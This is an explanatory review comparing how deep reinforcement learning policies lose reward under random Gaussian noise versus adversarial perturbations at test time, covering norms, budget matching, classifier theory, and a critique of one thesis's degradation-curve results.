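# How reinforcement learning policies degrade under Gaussian noise and under adversarial perturbations at test time

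## Policies, observations and the two kinds of perturbation

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Training produces a policy, a function that takes an observation of the current situation and returns an action. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. Such networks play video games, steer simulated cars and make simulated robots walk. Many of them learn in a simulator whose readings are exact. *When Sensors Fail* (Vogt-Lowell, Tsiligkaridis and colleagues, 2026) notes that most policy designs implicitly assume noise-free states, while real systems must work with observations that drift.

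Researchers take a finished policy, corrupt its inputs or outputs, and measure how much reward it loses. Some add random noise, usually Gaussian, which does not depend on the policy. Others run an attack, a procedure that searches for perturbations that lower this particular policy's reward. The use of random noise comes from control engineering, where engineers have long modelled sensor error as zero-mean Gaussian noise, as in the textbook control problem that Venkataraman and Seiler (2018) review. Attacks came from image classification, where a tiny change to a picture can make a network mislabel it.

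Rodić (2025), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Proximal Policy Optimization to Test-Time Corruptions*, complains that robustness studies usually consider only one type of perturbation or one environment. If so, anyone who wants to know which type of perturbation does more damage has to compare results from experiments not designed for comparison.

### A pole on a cart

CartPole is one of the simplest environments in this literature. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a frictionless track, and the policy has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* documents a widely used software version. At every step, the policy receives four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then selects one of the two actions, and every step earns a reward of 1. The run ends when the pole tips more than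 12 degrees, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps have passed.

One such run is an episode, and the return is the total reward collected in it. In CartPole, the return is the number of steps the policy lasts, up to a maximum of 500. The clean return is the return without any perturbation.

This set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a reward function R, and transition probabilities p that give the chance of each next state from the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state, which must include everything from the past that affects the future. CartPole's four numbers meet this requirement, but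 a single photograph of the cart would not, because it does not show which way the pole is swinging.

A policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. Training algorithms usually maximise a discounted return, in which a reward k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ, with γ a little below 1. Robustness tests mostly report the undiscounted sum of rewards.

### What "test time" leaves out

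Test time begins when training has stopped and the policy's parameters no longer change. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) describe *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* as the first work to attack a reinforcement learning policy at this stage. They let an adversary make limited changes to the raw input before it reached a fully trained policy network. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, also sorts attacks on machine learning systems by life cycle stage.

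The restriction rules out poisoning, which is interference with what a policy learns from. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys many poisoning attacks, in which someone falsifies the rewards or alters the rules of the training environment so that the agent learns the wrong behaviour. Some are hard to classify. MARNet, for example, plants triggers during training, and the agents then perform normally until they encounter one. The damage appears at test time, but it comes from parameters corrupted during training, so MARNet counts as poisoning.

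*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) observes that only training uses the reward function. Perturbing rewards at test time would therefore not change how a trained policy acts. Experimenters still add up rewards at test time, but only to measure the policy's performance.

*Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a self-driving car. An adversary can perturb the car's camera or lidar input, poison its rewards during training, or manipulate its actuators once it is on the road. Of these attacks, only those on the sensors or actuators after training count as test-time perturbations.

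### Gaussian, uniform and adversarial perturbations

Let s be the true state and s′ the observation that reaches the policy. Under Gaussian noise,

s′ = s + z, with z drawn from N(0, σ²I).

At every step, the experimenter adds to each number in the observation an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Rodić uses this formula, arguing that Gaussian noise closely models real sensor error. That is partly true, but the noise at one step is independent of the noise at the step before, whereas a failing sensor tends to keep failing. Vogt-Lowell and colleagues study persistent faults for that reason.

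Uniform noise is drawn evenly from a bounded interval, say from −b to b, instead of from a normal distribution. Many papers simply call it "random". A uniform draw never exceeds b in magnitude, while a Gaussian draw lands more than three standard deviations from the mean about once in 370 times. A full CartPole episode involves 2,000 draws (four numbers at each of 500 steps), so with Gaussian noise about five of them will be that large.

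An adversarial perturbation involves a choice. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the standard definition. For each state s there is a permitted set B(s) of false observations, usually close neighbours of s, and the adversary is a function ν that picks one member of the set:

s′ = ν(s), with ν(s) in B(s), chosen to lower the return.

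Without this limit, the adversary could report any observation and the problem would be trivial. Usually B(s) contains every observation within distance ε of the true one, and ε is the attack's budget. The strongest adversary for a given policy is the ν that minimizes its expected return. Actual attacks only approximate this adversary, many by using the network's gradients.

In all three cases the true state of the environment stays the same. Suppose the pole leans 0.03 radians to the right and an error of −0.05 turns the reading into 0.02 radians to the left. The policy, which would have pushed the cart right to get back under the pole, now pushes left, and the real lean grows. Schott and colleagues note that a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision. Here, the changed decision leaves the pole closer to falling when the next error occurs.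 *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies this compounding along the trajectory as what separates the problem from attacks on classifiers, which make one decision at a time.

Zhang and colleagues turned the dependence on decisions into a theorem. Let D be the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted false observation can produce in any state. (They measure it by total variation distance, which for CartPole is just the change in the probability of pushing left.) The drop in expected discounted return under the strongest adversary is then at most αD, where

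α = 2[1 + γ/(1−γ)²] × the largest possible reward in one step.

The theorem explains how perturbations cause harm, but it is little help in predicting how much. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, and a reward of 1 per step, α is 19,802, while the discounted return in CartPole cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if no permitted observation changes the probability of a push by more than about half a percentage point. In any real case, the size of the loss has to be measured.

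### Sensors, actuators and changed physics

A perturbation of the observation channel corrupts what the policy receives. A perturbation of the action channel leaves the observation unchanged but alters the policy's chosen action before the environment executes it. A perturbation can also change the environment itself, by making the robot heavier or the floor more slippery.

Sensor error, such as a GPS reading that is a few metres off, occurs in the observation channel. Actuator error, such as a motor delivering less force than commanded, occurs in the action channel. Tampering, or deliberate interference, can occur anywhere. Schott and colleagues mention adversarial patches on road signs, falsified sensor readings in power grids and altered actuator commands in industrial plants.

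Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, define two ways to perturb actions. In the first, an adversary's action replaces the policy's action with probability α (a different α from the one above), which they liken to a sudden push. In the second, the environment executes the mixture (1−α)a + αā, where a is the policy's action and ā the adversary's, which is more like a constant force. They note that a heavier robot behaves rather as if an adversary were pushing against it, so perturbed actions are not sharply distinct from changed physics. In their surveys, Schott and colleagues classify perturbed actions under altered dynamics, while Xu and colleagues give them a separate category. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) also gives them a separate category, in a benchmark that can disrupt observations,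 actions and environments in over sixty tasks.

Action perturbations are worth treating separately because they are applied like observation perturbations but affect the system more like changes to the physics. Perturbing an observation or an action only requires editing the numbers passed between the policy and the environment, which works in any environment, whereas changing the physics requires modifying the simulator. However, a changed action or a changed mass alters the true state directly, while a changed observation does so only by misleading the policy. Showing that a policy copes with extra weight therefore does not show that it can cope with a noisy sensor, although papers use the word "robust" for both.

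### The environments and algorithms that recur

Apart from CartPole, a handful of environments turn up again and again.

| Environment | What the policy receives | What it controls | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | Recent screen images | A paddle, up or down | Points won minus points lost, from −21 to +21 |
| MuJoCo walking robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and others) | Positions, joint angles and velocities | The torque at each joint, on a continuous scale | Mainly moving forward |
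| LunarLander | Eight numbers, including position, speed and tilt | Three engines on a small spacecraft | A soft landing on the pad |
| highway-env | Positions and speeds of nearby vehicles | Accelerating, braking, changing lane | Driving fast without collisions |

MuJoCo is a physics simulator whose robots range from the one-legged Hopper to the four-legged Ant. The Pong policies that Huang and colleagues attacked received the last four screen images, each 84 by 84 pixels, so an attack could change 28,224 numbers, compared with four in CartPole.

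The algorithms train policies in different ways. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates how much discounted reward would follow each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. A3C trains an "actor", which outputs action probabilities, and a "critic", which estimates how good the current state is, using experience from several copies of the agent running in parallel. PPO (proximal policy optimization) also learns action probabilities, and clips each update to limit how much the policy changes at once. DDPG is an actor-critic method for continuous actions, and its actor outputs a single action rather than probabilities. TD3 refines DDPG by training two critics and using the lower estimate. SAC trains a randomised policy and adds a reward bonus for varied actions.

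The way a policy chooses actions affects what a perturbation can do. An error in the observation doesn't change a DQN policy's action until it is large enough to change which action ranks first, at which point the policy switches abruptly to a different one. If the policy sets joint torques instead, every error will usually shift its output a little.

### Why people run both tests

Random noise represents the conditions a designer expects. Gu and colleagues justify using it by noting that stochastic noise is everywhere in sensors and mechanical hardware. Wisniewski (2024) argues that engineers need to understand how sensor faults affect drones and autonomous road vehicles before relying on them, which is true even when there is no attacker.

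Attacks are clearly useful when a real adversary exists, but Zhang and colleagues mostly argue from safety. Their example is a car that plans its route from an imprecise GPS position and hits a wall. The average GPS error may be harmless, but an error that places the car on the wrong side of the wall can cause the crash. An attack searches for that error, while random sampling might take a very long time to find it.

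A worst-case figure can reflect a case that is extremely unlikely. An attack on CartPole can push the angle reading the wrong way at every critical moment, which random sensor noise would almost never do. Schott and colleagues warn that a large permitted set B(s) includes highly unrealistic scenarios, and that a policy trained to withstand all of them may end up choosing its actions uniformly at random. The weight a worst-case figure deserves therefore depends heavily on how B(s) was defined.

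The two tests also estimate different quantities. Noise tests estimate the average return over many draws, while attacks are used to estimate the minimum return over a permitted set of perturbations. If the noise always stays within that set, as uniform noise of the right width does, the true minimum cannot be higher than the average. This isn't guaranteed for Gaussian noise, because some of its draws fall outside any bounded set. An attack may also miss the minimum, so the return measured under attack is only an upper bound on the worst-case return. A high return can mean that the policy is robust or that the attack was poor.

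## When two perturbations are the same size

Suppose an experimenter adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 to a policy's observations, then runs an attack with ε = 0.1 and finds that the attack reduces reward more. The two values are equal, but σ is the standard deviation of the error in each reading, while ε is usually the largest error the attack is allowed to add to any reading. Whether the comparison is fair depends on how one measures the size of a whole perturbation.

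The usual measure is a norm. For a perturbation δ = (δ₁, …, δ_d) of an observation that contains d numbers, three norms matter here:

- the l∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest |δᵢ|;
- the l2 norm, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), is the ordinary length of δ;
- the l1 norm, ‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + … + |δ_d|, is the total change.

Shifting all four CartPole readings by 0.1 gives an l∞ norm of 0.1, an l2 norm of 0.2 and an l1 norm of 0.4. Shifting only one of them by 0.1 gives 0.1 in every norm. An l∞ budget therefore lets an attack change every reading by the full amount, whereas under an l2 budget a change to one reading reduces how far the others can move. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes l∞ as the common choice for images and l2 as often preferred for physical states, though Zhang and colleagues also used l∞ for the MuJoCo robots.

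Gaussian noise has no maximum, but its l2 length is predictable in high dimensions. The squared length is a sum of d independent terms, each with mean σ², so it averages dσ². The length stays close to σ√d, with a standard deviation of about 0.7σ however large d becomes. For a 42 by 42 image (d = 1,764) and σ = 0.1, nearly every draw has a length between 4.0 and 4.4. About a third of the pixels change by more than 0.1, and the largest change is typically around 0.35.

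On an observation of 1,764 pixels, an attack with ε = 0.1 that changes every pixel by the full 0.1 has an l2 length of 0.1 × √1,764 = 4.2. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 has the same typical length, but its largest change to any one pixel is much bigger. Even in CartPole, which has only four readings, this noise would exceed the attack's l∞ limit of 0.1 on 78% of steps.

### What an attack gains by choosing its direction

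A policy with two actions might compute a score w·s = w₁s₁ + … + w_d s_d and pick one action when the score is positive and the other when it is negative. Gaussian noise z with independent components, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ, changes the score by w·z. This change has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂. Most of the effect of the noise cancels because some components raise the score and others lower it.

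An attack can prevent the cancellation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked this out for image classifiers. Under an l∞ budget, the best way to raise a linear score is to shift each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the best way to lower it is to do the reverse. Every input then contributes in the same direction, and the score moves by

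ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

If all d weights have magnitude m, then ‖w‖₁ = dm and ‖w‖₂ = √d·m. The attack's effect therefore grows in proportion to d, the number of inputs, while the effect of noise grows in proportion to √d.

To compare them under the same limit, replace the Gaussian noise with uniform noise on [−ε, ε], which has a standard deviation of ε/√3 in each input. Then

attack's shift ÷ standard deviation of the noise's shift = εdm ÷ (ε√d·m/√3) = √(3d).

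The table applies this to CartPole, the MuJoCo robots Hopper and Ant, and the 42 by 42 Pong frames used as policy input in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies* (Kos and Song, 2017).

| Observation | d | √(3d) |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 3.5 |
| Hopper | 11 | 5.7 |
| Ant | 111 | 18 |
| 42 by 42 image | 1,764 | 73 |

These ratios lead to large differences in how often an action changes. Suppose the score is above zero by half the distance the attack can move it. The attack then changes the action every time, while uniform noise changes it once in 24 draws when d = 4 and about once in 635 when d = 11. When d = 111, the boundary is more than nine standard deviations away, so noise would never cross it in any experiment.

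An l∞ attack gains most when the weights are equal. In general the ratio is √3·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, and Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise*, analysed how it depends on the weights. If only one input matters, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is 1 and extra dimensions give the attack no advantage. If the weights point in a random direction, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ approaches √(2d/π), about 80% of √d. A CartPole policy that relied equally on the pole's angle and angular velocity and ignored the cart would have a ratio of 2.4 instead of 3.5.

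The cancellation also requires noise with mean zero. Kos and Song drew their noise uniformly from 0 to β, which brightens every pixel by β/2 on average. If all the weights were equal and positive, this brightening would move the score half as far as an attack with ε = β, though most of this effect would cancel if the weights had mixed signs. Because of this shift in brightness, the ratio √(3d) does not apply to their noise.

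### Classifiers that are not linear

A policy that chooses among a few actions has the same form as a classifier, with actions as labels. Both have decision boundaries, where a small change in the input switches the output. The theory of random and adversarial noise comes from work on classifiers, starting with simple ones. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) distinguished the two kinds of robustness for linear and quadratic classifiers in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*.

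Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the analysis to curved boundaries. They compared the shortest l2 distance from an input to the boundary with the distance to the boundary in a random direction. For a linear classifier, the distance in a random direction is longer by a factor of about √d, because a random direction in d dimensions points only slightly towards the boundary. They proved that the same scaling holds for a nonlinear classifier if its boundaries are smooth and nearly flat. The flatness condition is strict, since the curvature multiplied by the shortest distance must be no more than 0.2/d, divided by a further constant.

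They also considered an attack restricted to a random m-dimensional subspace, and showed that it needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one. When m is 1% of d, the perturbation needs to be only about ten times as long. On four image networks, with m between d/4 and d/100, the average distances they measured were within 10% of this prediction. Curvature is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, so they supported the flatness assumption with two-dimensional slices through the boundary.

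Their theory is limited to the l2 norm, as *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) points out. Franceschi and colleagues covered other norms, including l∞, for boundaries that are approximately flat near the input. They tested their result on 200 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19, a large image network, and their estimate closely matched the amount of uniform noise needed to change 1.5% of the network's labels.

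Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, reasoned in the opposite direction, from errors under noise to the existence of adversarial examples. If a linear classifier errs on a fraction μ of Gaussian perturbations of an input, its nearest error lies at l2 distance

−σΦ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, that distance is 0.23 in any number of dimensions. A typical noise draw has length 0.17 in three dimensions but 5.54 in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image. In the image, then, a classifier that survives 99% of random perturbations of length 5.54 still has an error more than twenty times closer.

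Real networks roughly fit the formula. For one ImageNet photograph, noise with σ = 0.08 produced a particular wrong label 0.1% of the time, so the formula predicts an error with that label at distance 0.246. Ford and colleagues found one at 0.189, while the noisy images were about 31.4 from the photograph. When they searched for any wrong label, they found one at 0.024, so the distance predicted from one label's error rate can be much larger than the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

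They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which does not require a flat boundary. If a model errs on a fraction μ of noisy inputs, with μ below one half, then at least half of those noisy inputs lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for every model, but the bound applies to the noisy inputs, not to the clean input at their centre.

The assumption of flatness is still the weak point. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it for an attack that shifts each input by the sign of the network's gradient, and found more nonlinearity in the attack's direction than in random directions. It concluded that this contradicts the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues. Ford and colleagues also found an exception in a network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, it classified 78.2% of digits correctly, compared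 with 96.9% for an ordinarily trained network.

Kos and Song took a single Pong frame and plotted the action their policy chose across a plane spanned by the attack direction and a random direction. The regions where the policy chose the same action were fragmented, even after they merged actions that had the same effect in the game. This is only one frame, but its boundaries look little like the smooth, nearly flat ones the theory needs. The √d rule is therefore a reasonable guide to the order of magnitude for image inputs, but a much less reliable one for a particular policy.

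### What an episode adds

All these results concern one decision on one input, and they assume that a small perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. They predict under what conditions an output changes, but a test of a policy measures return, which depends on at which steps the changes happen and what follows them.

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Pong, where the policy's action matters far more when the ball is approaching the paddle than when it is moving away. An attack can concentrate on those moments. To allow for this, they set one l2 budget B for the whole episode:

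√(‖δ₁‖₂² + ‖δ₂‖₂² + …) ≤ B, where δ_t is now the whole perturbation at step t.

An attack that shifts all four CartPole readings by 0.1 at each of 500 steps has a total L2 norm of 0.1 × √2,000, or about 4.5. Unless the perturbation at each step is also limited, an attack with the same total could misreport the cart's position by 4.5 units at a single step, which is almost the full width of the permitted track.

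An attack can also react to what has already happened in an episode. Kumar and colleagues show that guarantees based on Gaussian noise for single images therefore do not carry over directly, and they had to prove a new version of the underlying theorem. An attack on a single image only moves the centre of the noise distribution, but in an episode the next perturbation can depend on earlier noise and actions, which changes the distribution's shape.

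Gaussian noise is also drawn many times in an episode, so an action change with a probability of one in 635 will happen once or twice in 1,000 steps on average. But independent errors tend to cancel over time. If a policy sets a torque, 100 independent errors in that torque add up to about ten times a typical error, while 100 equal errors in the same direction add up to 100 times one error. This suggests a wider gap between noise and attacks than the classifier theory predicts. However, a policy can often correct its earlier mistakes because it observes their results, and many changed actions don't reduce the reward. The theory does not show which effect is larger.

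### Four ways to match sizes

An experimenter who wants to compare noise with an attack can match them in at least four ways.

Noise and an attack can be matched by their maximum size. Uniform noise on [−ε, ε] stays within the attack's l∞ budget, so if the noise does more harm on average, the attack was poor. The noise's typical error is still smaller than the attack's, with a root mean square of 0.58ε.

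Gaussian noise with σ = ε has the same root mean square error per reading as an attack that shifts every reading by ε. A paper that sets σ equal to ε therefore matches the two perturbations by root mean square, perhaps without intending to.

An experimenter can size both perturbations in the sensor's physical units, setting σ to the sensor's rated error and ε to its largest plausible error, say 3σ. This is the most useful choice for an engineer, but it allows the attack much larger errors than the noise usually produces.

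Two perturbations can be considered the same size if they have the same probability of changing the policy's action. To match them, the experimenter raises the noise until it changes as many actions as the attack does. Any remaining difference in return comes from which actions changed and when.

A simple policy shows how much the choice matters. Let its score be the sum of 11 readings, and suppose that over the states it visits, the score's distance from zero is spread evenly between 0 and 20. An attack with ε = 0.1 can move the score by 1.1, so it changes the action in 5.5% of states. (This ignores the effect of changed actions on later states.)

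| Matching rule | Noise | Actions changed by noise | Attack's changes per noise change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same physical units (ε = 3σ) | Gaussian, σ = 0.033 | 0.22% | 25 |
| Same maximum | Uniform on [−0.1, 0.1] | 0.38% | 14 |
| Same root mean square | Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 0.66% | 8.3 |
| Same probability | Gaussian, σ = 0.83 | 5.5% | 1 |

Every row uses the same policy and attack, but the attack appears anywhere from as effective as noise to 25 times as effective. With σ = 1, the noise would change more actions than the attack. A claim that attacks are "ten times worse than noise" therefore means little unless it specifies how the perturbation sizes were matched.

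The same problem arises when comparing attacks. Huang and colleagues compared attacks under three norms by giving each the budget needed to change every pixel by ε, which is ε√d in l2 and εd in l1. At equal ε, the l1 attack reduced the return most. Their input had 28,224 pixel values, so at ε = 0.001 the l1 budget was about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. That change has an l2 length of 5.3, more than thirty times the l2 attack's budget of 0.17. The budgets were equal only for a perturbation spread evenly over the screen, and the l1 attack concentrates its changes on a few pixels.

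### Raw and normalised observations

The same σ can represent very different amounts of noise for different variables in a single observation. In CartPole's raw units, σ = 0.1 for the cart's position is about 4% of the distance from the centre to the edge. For the pole's angle, it is 0.1 radians, or 5.7 degrees, which is nearly half the tilt that ends the episode.

Many training programs normalise observations by subtracting each reading's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both estimated from the states the policy visited. If the experimenter adds noise after this step, σ = 0.1 means a tenth of each reading's standard deviation. Suppose the pole's angle has a standard deviation of 0.02 radians under a good policy. Normalised noise with σ = 0.1 then amounts to 0.002 radians, a fiftieth of what the same σ would add to the raw angle. Under a clumsier policy, the same σ adds more physical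 noise because the pole swings more widely and its angle has a larger standard deviation.

Normalising makes a single budget more sensible across readings with different units. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) used it for that reason in classic control tasks. Zhang and colleagues also applied their MuJoCo budgets to normalised states, but chose a different ε for each task, from 0.05 for the two-legged Walker2d to 1.5 for Reacher, a robot arm. A larger loss in one task than in another may therefore reflect the budget as much as the policy. Image researchers can avoid ambiguity about units by stating which scale the budget uses. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) defines its budgets on raw pixel values from 0 to 1, then converts them when a classifier takes standardised inputs.

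Even in common units, readings are not equally important. In *Beyond L_∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) took a PPO policy for Hopper with a clean return of 3,547.9 and added a constant error to one of its 11 readings at a time. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle left the return at 3,583.8, averaged over 20 episodes. The same error in the torso's angular velocity cut it to 414.6. The most damaging reading to corrupt also changed with the size of the error. At 0.2 and 0.3, it was the robot's height.

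Their solution gives each reading its own range, recalculated at every state, and makes the ranges as large as possible while keeping the estimated loss of return within a chosen tolerance. This identifies which sensors a policy depends on and when. It is less suitable for deciding whether attacks do more harm than noise, because the size of the ranges already depends on the harm an attack could do within them.

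## What tests with Gaussian noise alone have found

The simplest robustness test runs a trained policy for a batch of episodes at each of several values of σ, with no attack. Plotting the mean return against σ gives a degradation curve. Rodić ran this test on four versions of PPO in a bachelor thesis at TU Delft. The experiment is small, but its results are hard to interpret for reasons that also apply to larger experiments.

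### Four versions of PPO in two environments

Plain PPO used a network with two hidden layers of 64 units. Recurrent PPO added an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer of ten units, which lets the policy use past observations. Noisy PPO used the plain network but trained on observations with Gaussian noise. Recurrent-Noisy PPO had the LSTM layer and trained on noisy observations. Rodić trained each version for 100,000 steps on CartPole and on highway-env, with five random seeds, then tested every policy for 100 episodes at each σ from 0 to 0.5 in steps of 0.1.

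Plain PPO's mean return on CartPole fell from nearly 500 without noise to about 160 at σ = 0.5. On highway-env it fell from about 30 to about 10. By default, highway-env has the policy make one decision per second and normalises the reward, so a return of 30 takes roughly half a minute of driving. A return of 10 could come from early crashes or from longer drives that earn less per second. Rodić lists success rate as a metric, which would help to distinguish these cases, but reports only returns and a summary of the curves in the results section.

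The most detailed figures compare Recurrent PPO with plain PPO. The table gives Recurrent PPO's mean return minus plain PPO's.

| σ | CartPole | highway-env |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −229 | not given |
| 0.1 | −248 | −4.9 |
| 0.2 | −259 | −6.3 |
| 0.3 | −63 | +2.1 |
| 0.4 | +121 | +4.2 |
| 0.5 | +132 | +3.6 |

In both environments, the policy with memory did worse at low noise and better at high noise. Rodić tested each difference with a paired t-test, which checks whether the average of the five differences between policies with the same seed is further from zero than chance would likely produce. All eleven tests gave p < 0.05. With a strict (Bonferroni) correction for eleven tests, two of the highway-env results, at σ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, would no longer be significant, but all the CartPole results still would be.

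The crossover on CartPole is real, but it is not clearly a benefit of memory. Recurrent PPO scored only about 270 out of 500 without noise and about 290 at σ = 0.5, so heavy noise barely changed the return of a policy that was already mediocre. The policy may have needed more than 100,000 steps of training.

### How much noise is σ = 0.5?

Rodić added the noise to CartPole's raw readings, so σ for the pole's angle is in radians. An episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, which Gymnasium's documentation gives as 0.2095 radians. A σ of 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees, is about 2.4 times that limit. With this much noise, the error in the angle reading is larger than any lean the pole can have during an episode on about two steps out of three. If the pole leans 0.1 radians to the right, about halfway to the limit, the reading shows it leaning left 42% of the time.

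Recurrent PPO overtakes plain PPO on CartPole somewhere between σ = 0.3 and σ = 0.4, where the angle reading is typically off by 17 to 23 degrees. It therefore does better only when that reading is close to useless. Noise this large is also unusual. *Analytic Planning under Uncertainty with Moment Closure* (2026) uses σ = 0.025 and σ = 0.05 in its Cartpole experiments, at most a tenth of Rodić's maximum.

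Surprisingly, plain PPO still lasts 160 steps under these conditions. One likely reason is that the errors are independent, so a wrong push at one step is often followed by a right one before the pole has moved far. The other three readings also help. For example, the same σ is only about a fifth of the distance from the centre of the track to its edge.

In highway-env, σ = 0.5 means something else. The documentation says the software normalises observations by default, and EnvPool, which reimplements the environment, gives their range as roughly −1 to 1. In the documentation's example, 100 metres becomes 1, so σ = 0.5 would be a standard deviation of 50 metres in the position of a nearby car. Each car also has a "presence" value, which is 1 if the car exists and 0 if that row of the observation is empty. With σ = 0.5, the presence value of an empty row is above 0.5 on 16% of steps. If Rodić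 kept these defaults, the two degradation curves are hardly comparable, even though both are plotted against σ.

*REINS* (2026), a study of planners for highway driving, avoids part of this problem by scaling the noise to each variable's own standard deviation, so readers can tell how severe it was. At 10%, the highest level tested, the collision rate of the paper's own planner rose from 5.67% to 8.14%, and the rate of Plan-R1, the strongest competitor, rose from 12.83% to 19.87%. The *REINS* planner checks each action by simulating several steps ahead, so its results are weak evidence of how a plain PPO policy would degrade.

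### The area under the degradation curve

To reduce each curve to one number, Rodić uses the normalised area under the degradation curve, or AUDC. If μ(σ) is the mean return at noise level σ, then

AUDC = ∫ μ(σ) dσ ÷ [0.5 × μ(0)], with the integral running from σ = 0 to σ = 0.5.

A policy's score is its average return over the whole noise range, divided by its return without noise. A policy that keeps its full return at every noise level scores 1.

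Because AUDC divides a policy's average return over the noise range by its clean return, a policy can have a higher AUDC than another while earning less. Joining the CartPole differences in the table with straight lines and averaging them over the noise range gives −99, so Recurrent PPO earned about 99 points less per episode than plain PPO. Yet in the results section Rodić gives Recurrent PPO the highest AUDC of all four versions on CartPole. If plain PPO averaged 350 over the range, its AUDC would be 350/500 = 0.70. Recurrent PPO would have averaged 251, but dividing by its clean return of about 271 gives 0.93.

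As an extreme example, a CartPole policy that always pushes left ignores its observations, so noise doesn't affect it. It drops the pole almost immediately at every σ, yet its AUDC is a perfect 1. AUDC measures how flat a curve is, and a curve can be flat because the policy is robust or because its return was already low without noise. The unnormalised average, shown next to the clean return, is a better guide for choosing a policy.

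Rodić also gives a version of the formula for a finite number of noise levels:

AUDC ≈ [μ(σ₁)Δσ + … + μ(σ_M)Δσ] ÷ [M × μ(0)],

where M is the number of levels and Δσ the gap between them. This one contains an error. With six levels 0.1 apart, a perfectly flat curve gives 6 × 0.1 × μ(0) ÷ [6 × μ(0)] = 0.1, when the answer should be 1. Rodić reports an AUDC of 0.80 for Recurrent-Noisy PPO on CartPole, which the printed formula could produce only if the return under noise rose far above the clean return. Presumably the code left out Δσ, which would fix the problem.

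There are other inconsistencies, and they mostly affect the policies that trained with noise:

- Rodić chose a training noise of σ = 0.1 after a search, but later gives the value as 0.2. The search also ranked noise levels by clean return, so it could not show which level protects best.
- The results section gives the highest AUDC to Recurrent PPO on CartPole and to Recurrent-Noisy PPO on highway-env. The conclusion gives it to Noisy PPO in both.
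- The conclusion claims that both noise-trained versions beat plain PPO significantly at every noise level, but the thesis tabulates tests only for Recurrent PPO.

The highway-env curves suggest that training with noise can improve a policy's return under noise at test time. At σ = 0.5, Noisy PPO still had a return above 18 and Recurrent-Noisy PPO's was slightly higher, while plain PPO's was about 10.

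### Walking robots

Policies for the MuJoCo robots lose more, and at smaller σ. Gu and colleagues trained PPO without noise on HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, and then tested it with Gaussian noise. They published the results as graphs, and *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) gives them in a table. Observation noise with σ = 0.1 cut the return from 5,751 to 901, a loss of 84%, and σ = 0.15 cut it to 616.

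Gaussian noise on the actions did less damage, leaving a return of 3,790 at σ = 0.1 (a 34% loss) and 3,072 at σ = 0.15 (a 47% loss). Equal standard deviations need not be equally strong changes, as Wibowo and colleagues point out, so these results don't show that HalfCheetah tolerates bad motors better than bad sensors. Observations and actions have different units, and actions also have limits. *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, clips each noisy action to the range from −1 to 1. With this clipping, half of all noise draws have no effect on a joint where the policy already commands full torque.

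Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) ran broader tests in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*. They trained PPO, DDPG and SAC on four MuJoCo robots for a million steps, with five seeds, and ran 100 episodes at each noise level. The table shows mean returns under Gaussian observation noise for some of their policies that had no robust training.

| Robot and algorithm | σ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
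|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 1,280 | 883 | 566 | 338 | 175 |
| HalfCheetah, DDPG | 2,598 | 705 | −17 | −278 | −421 |
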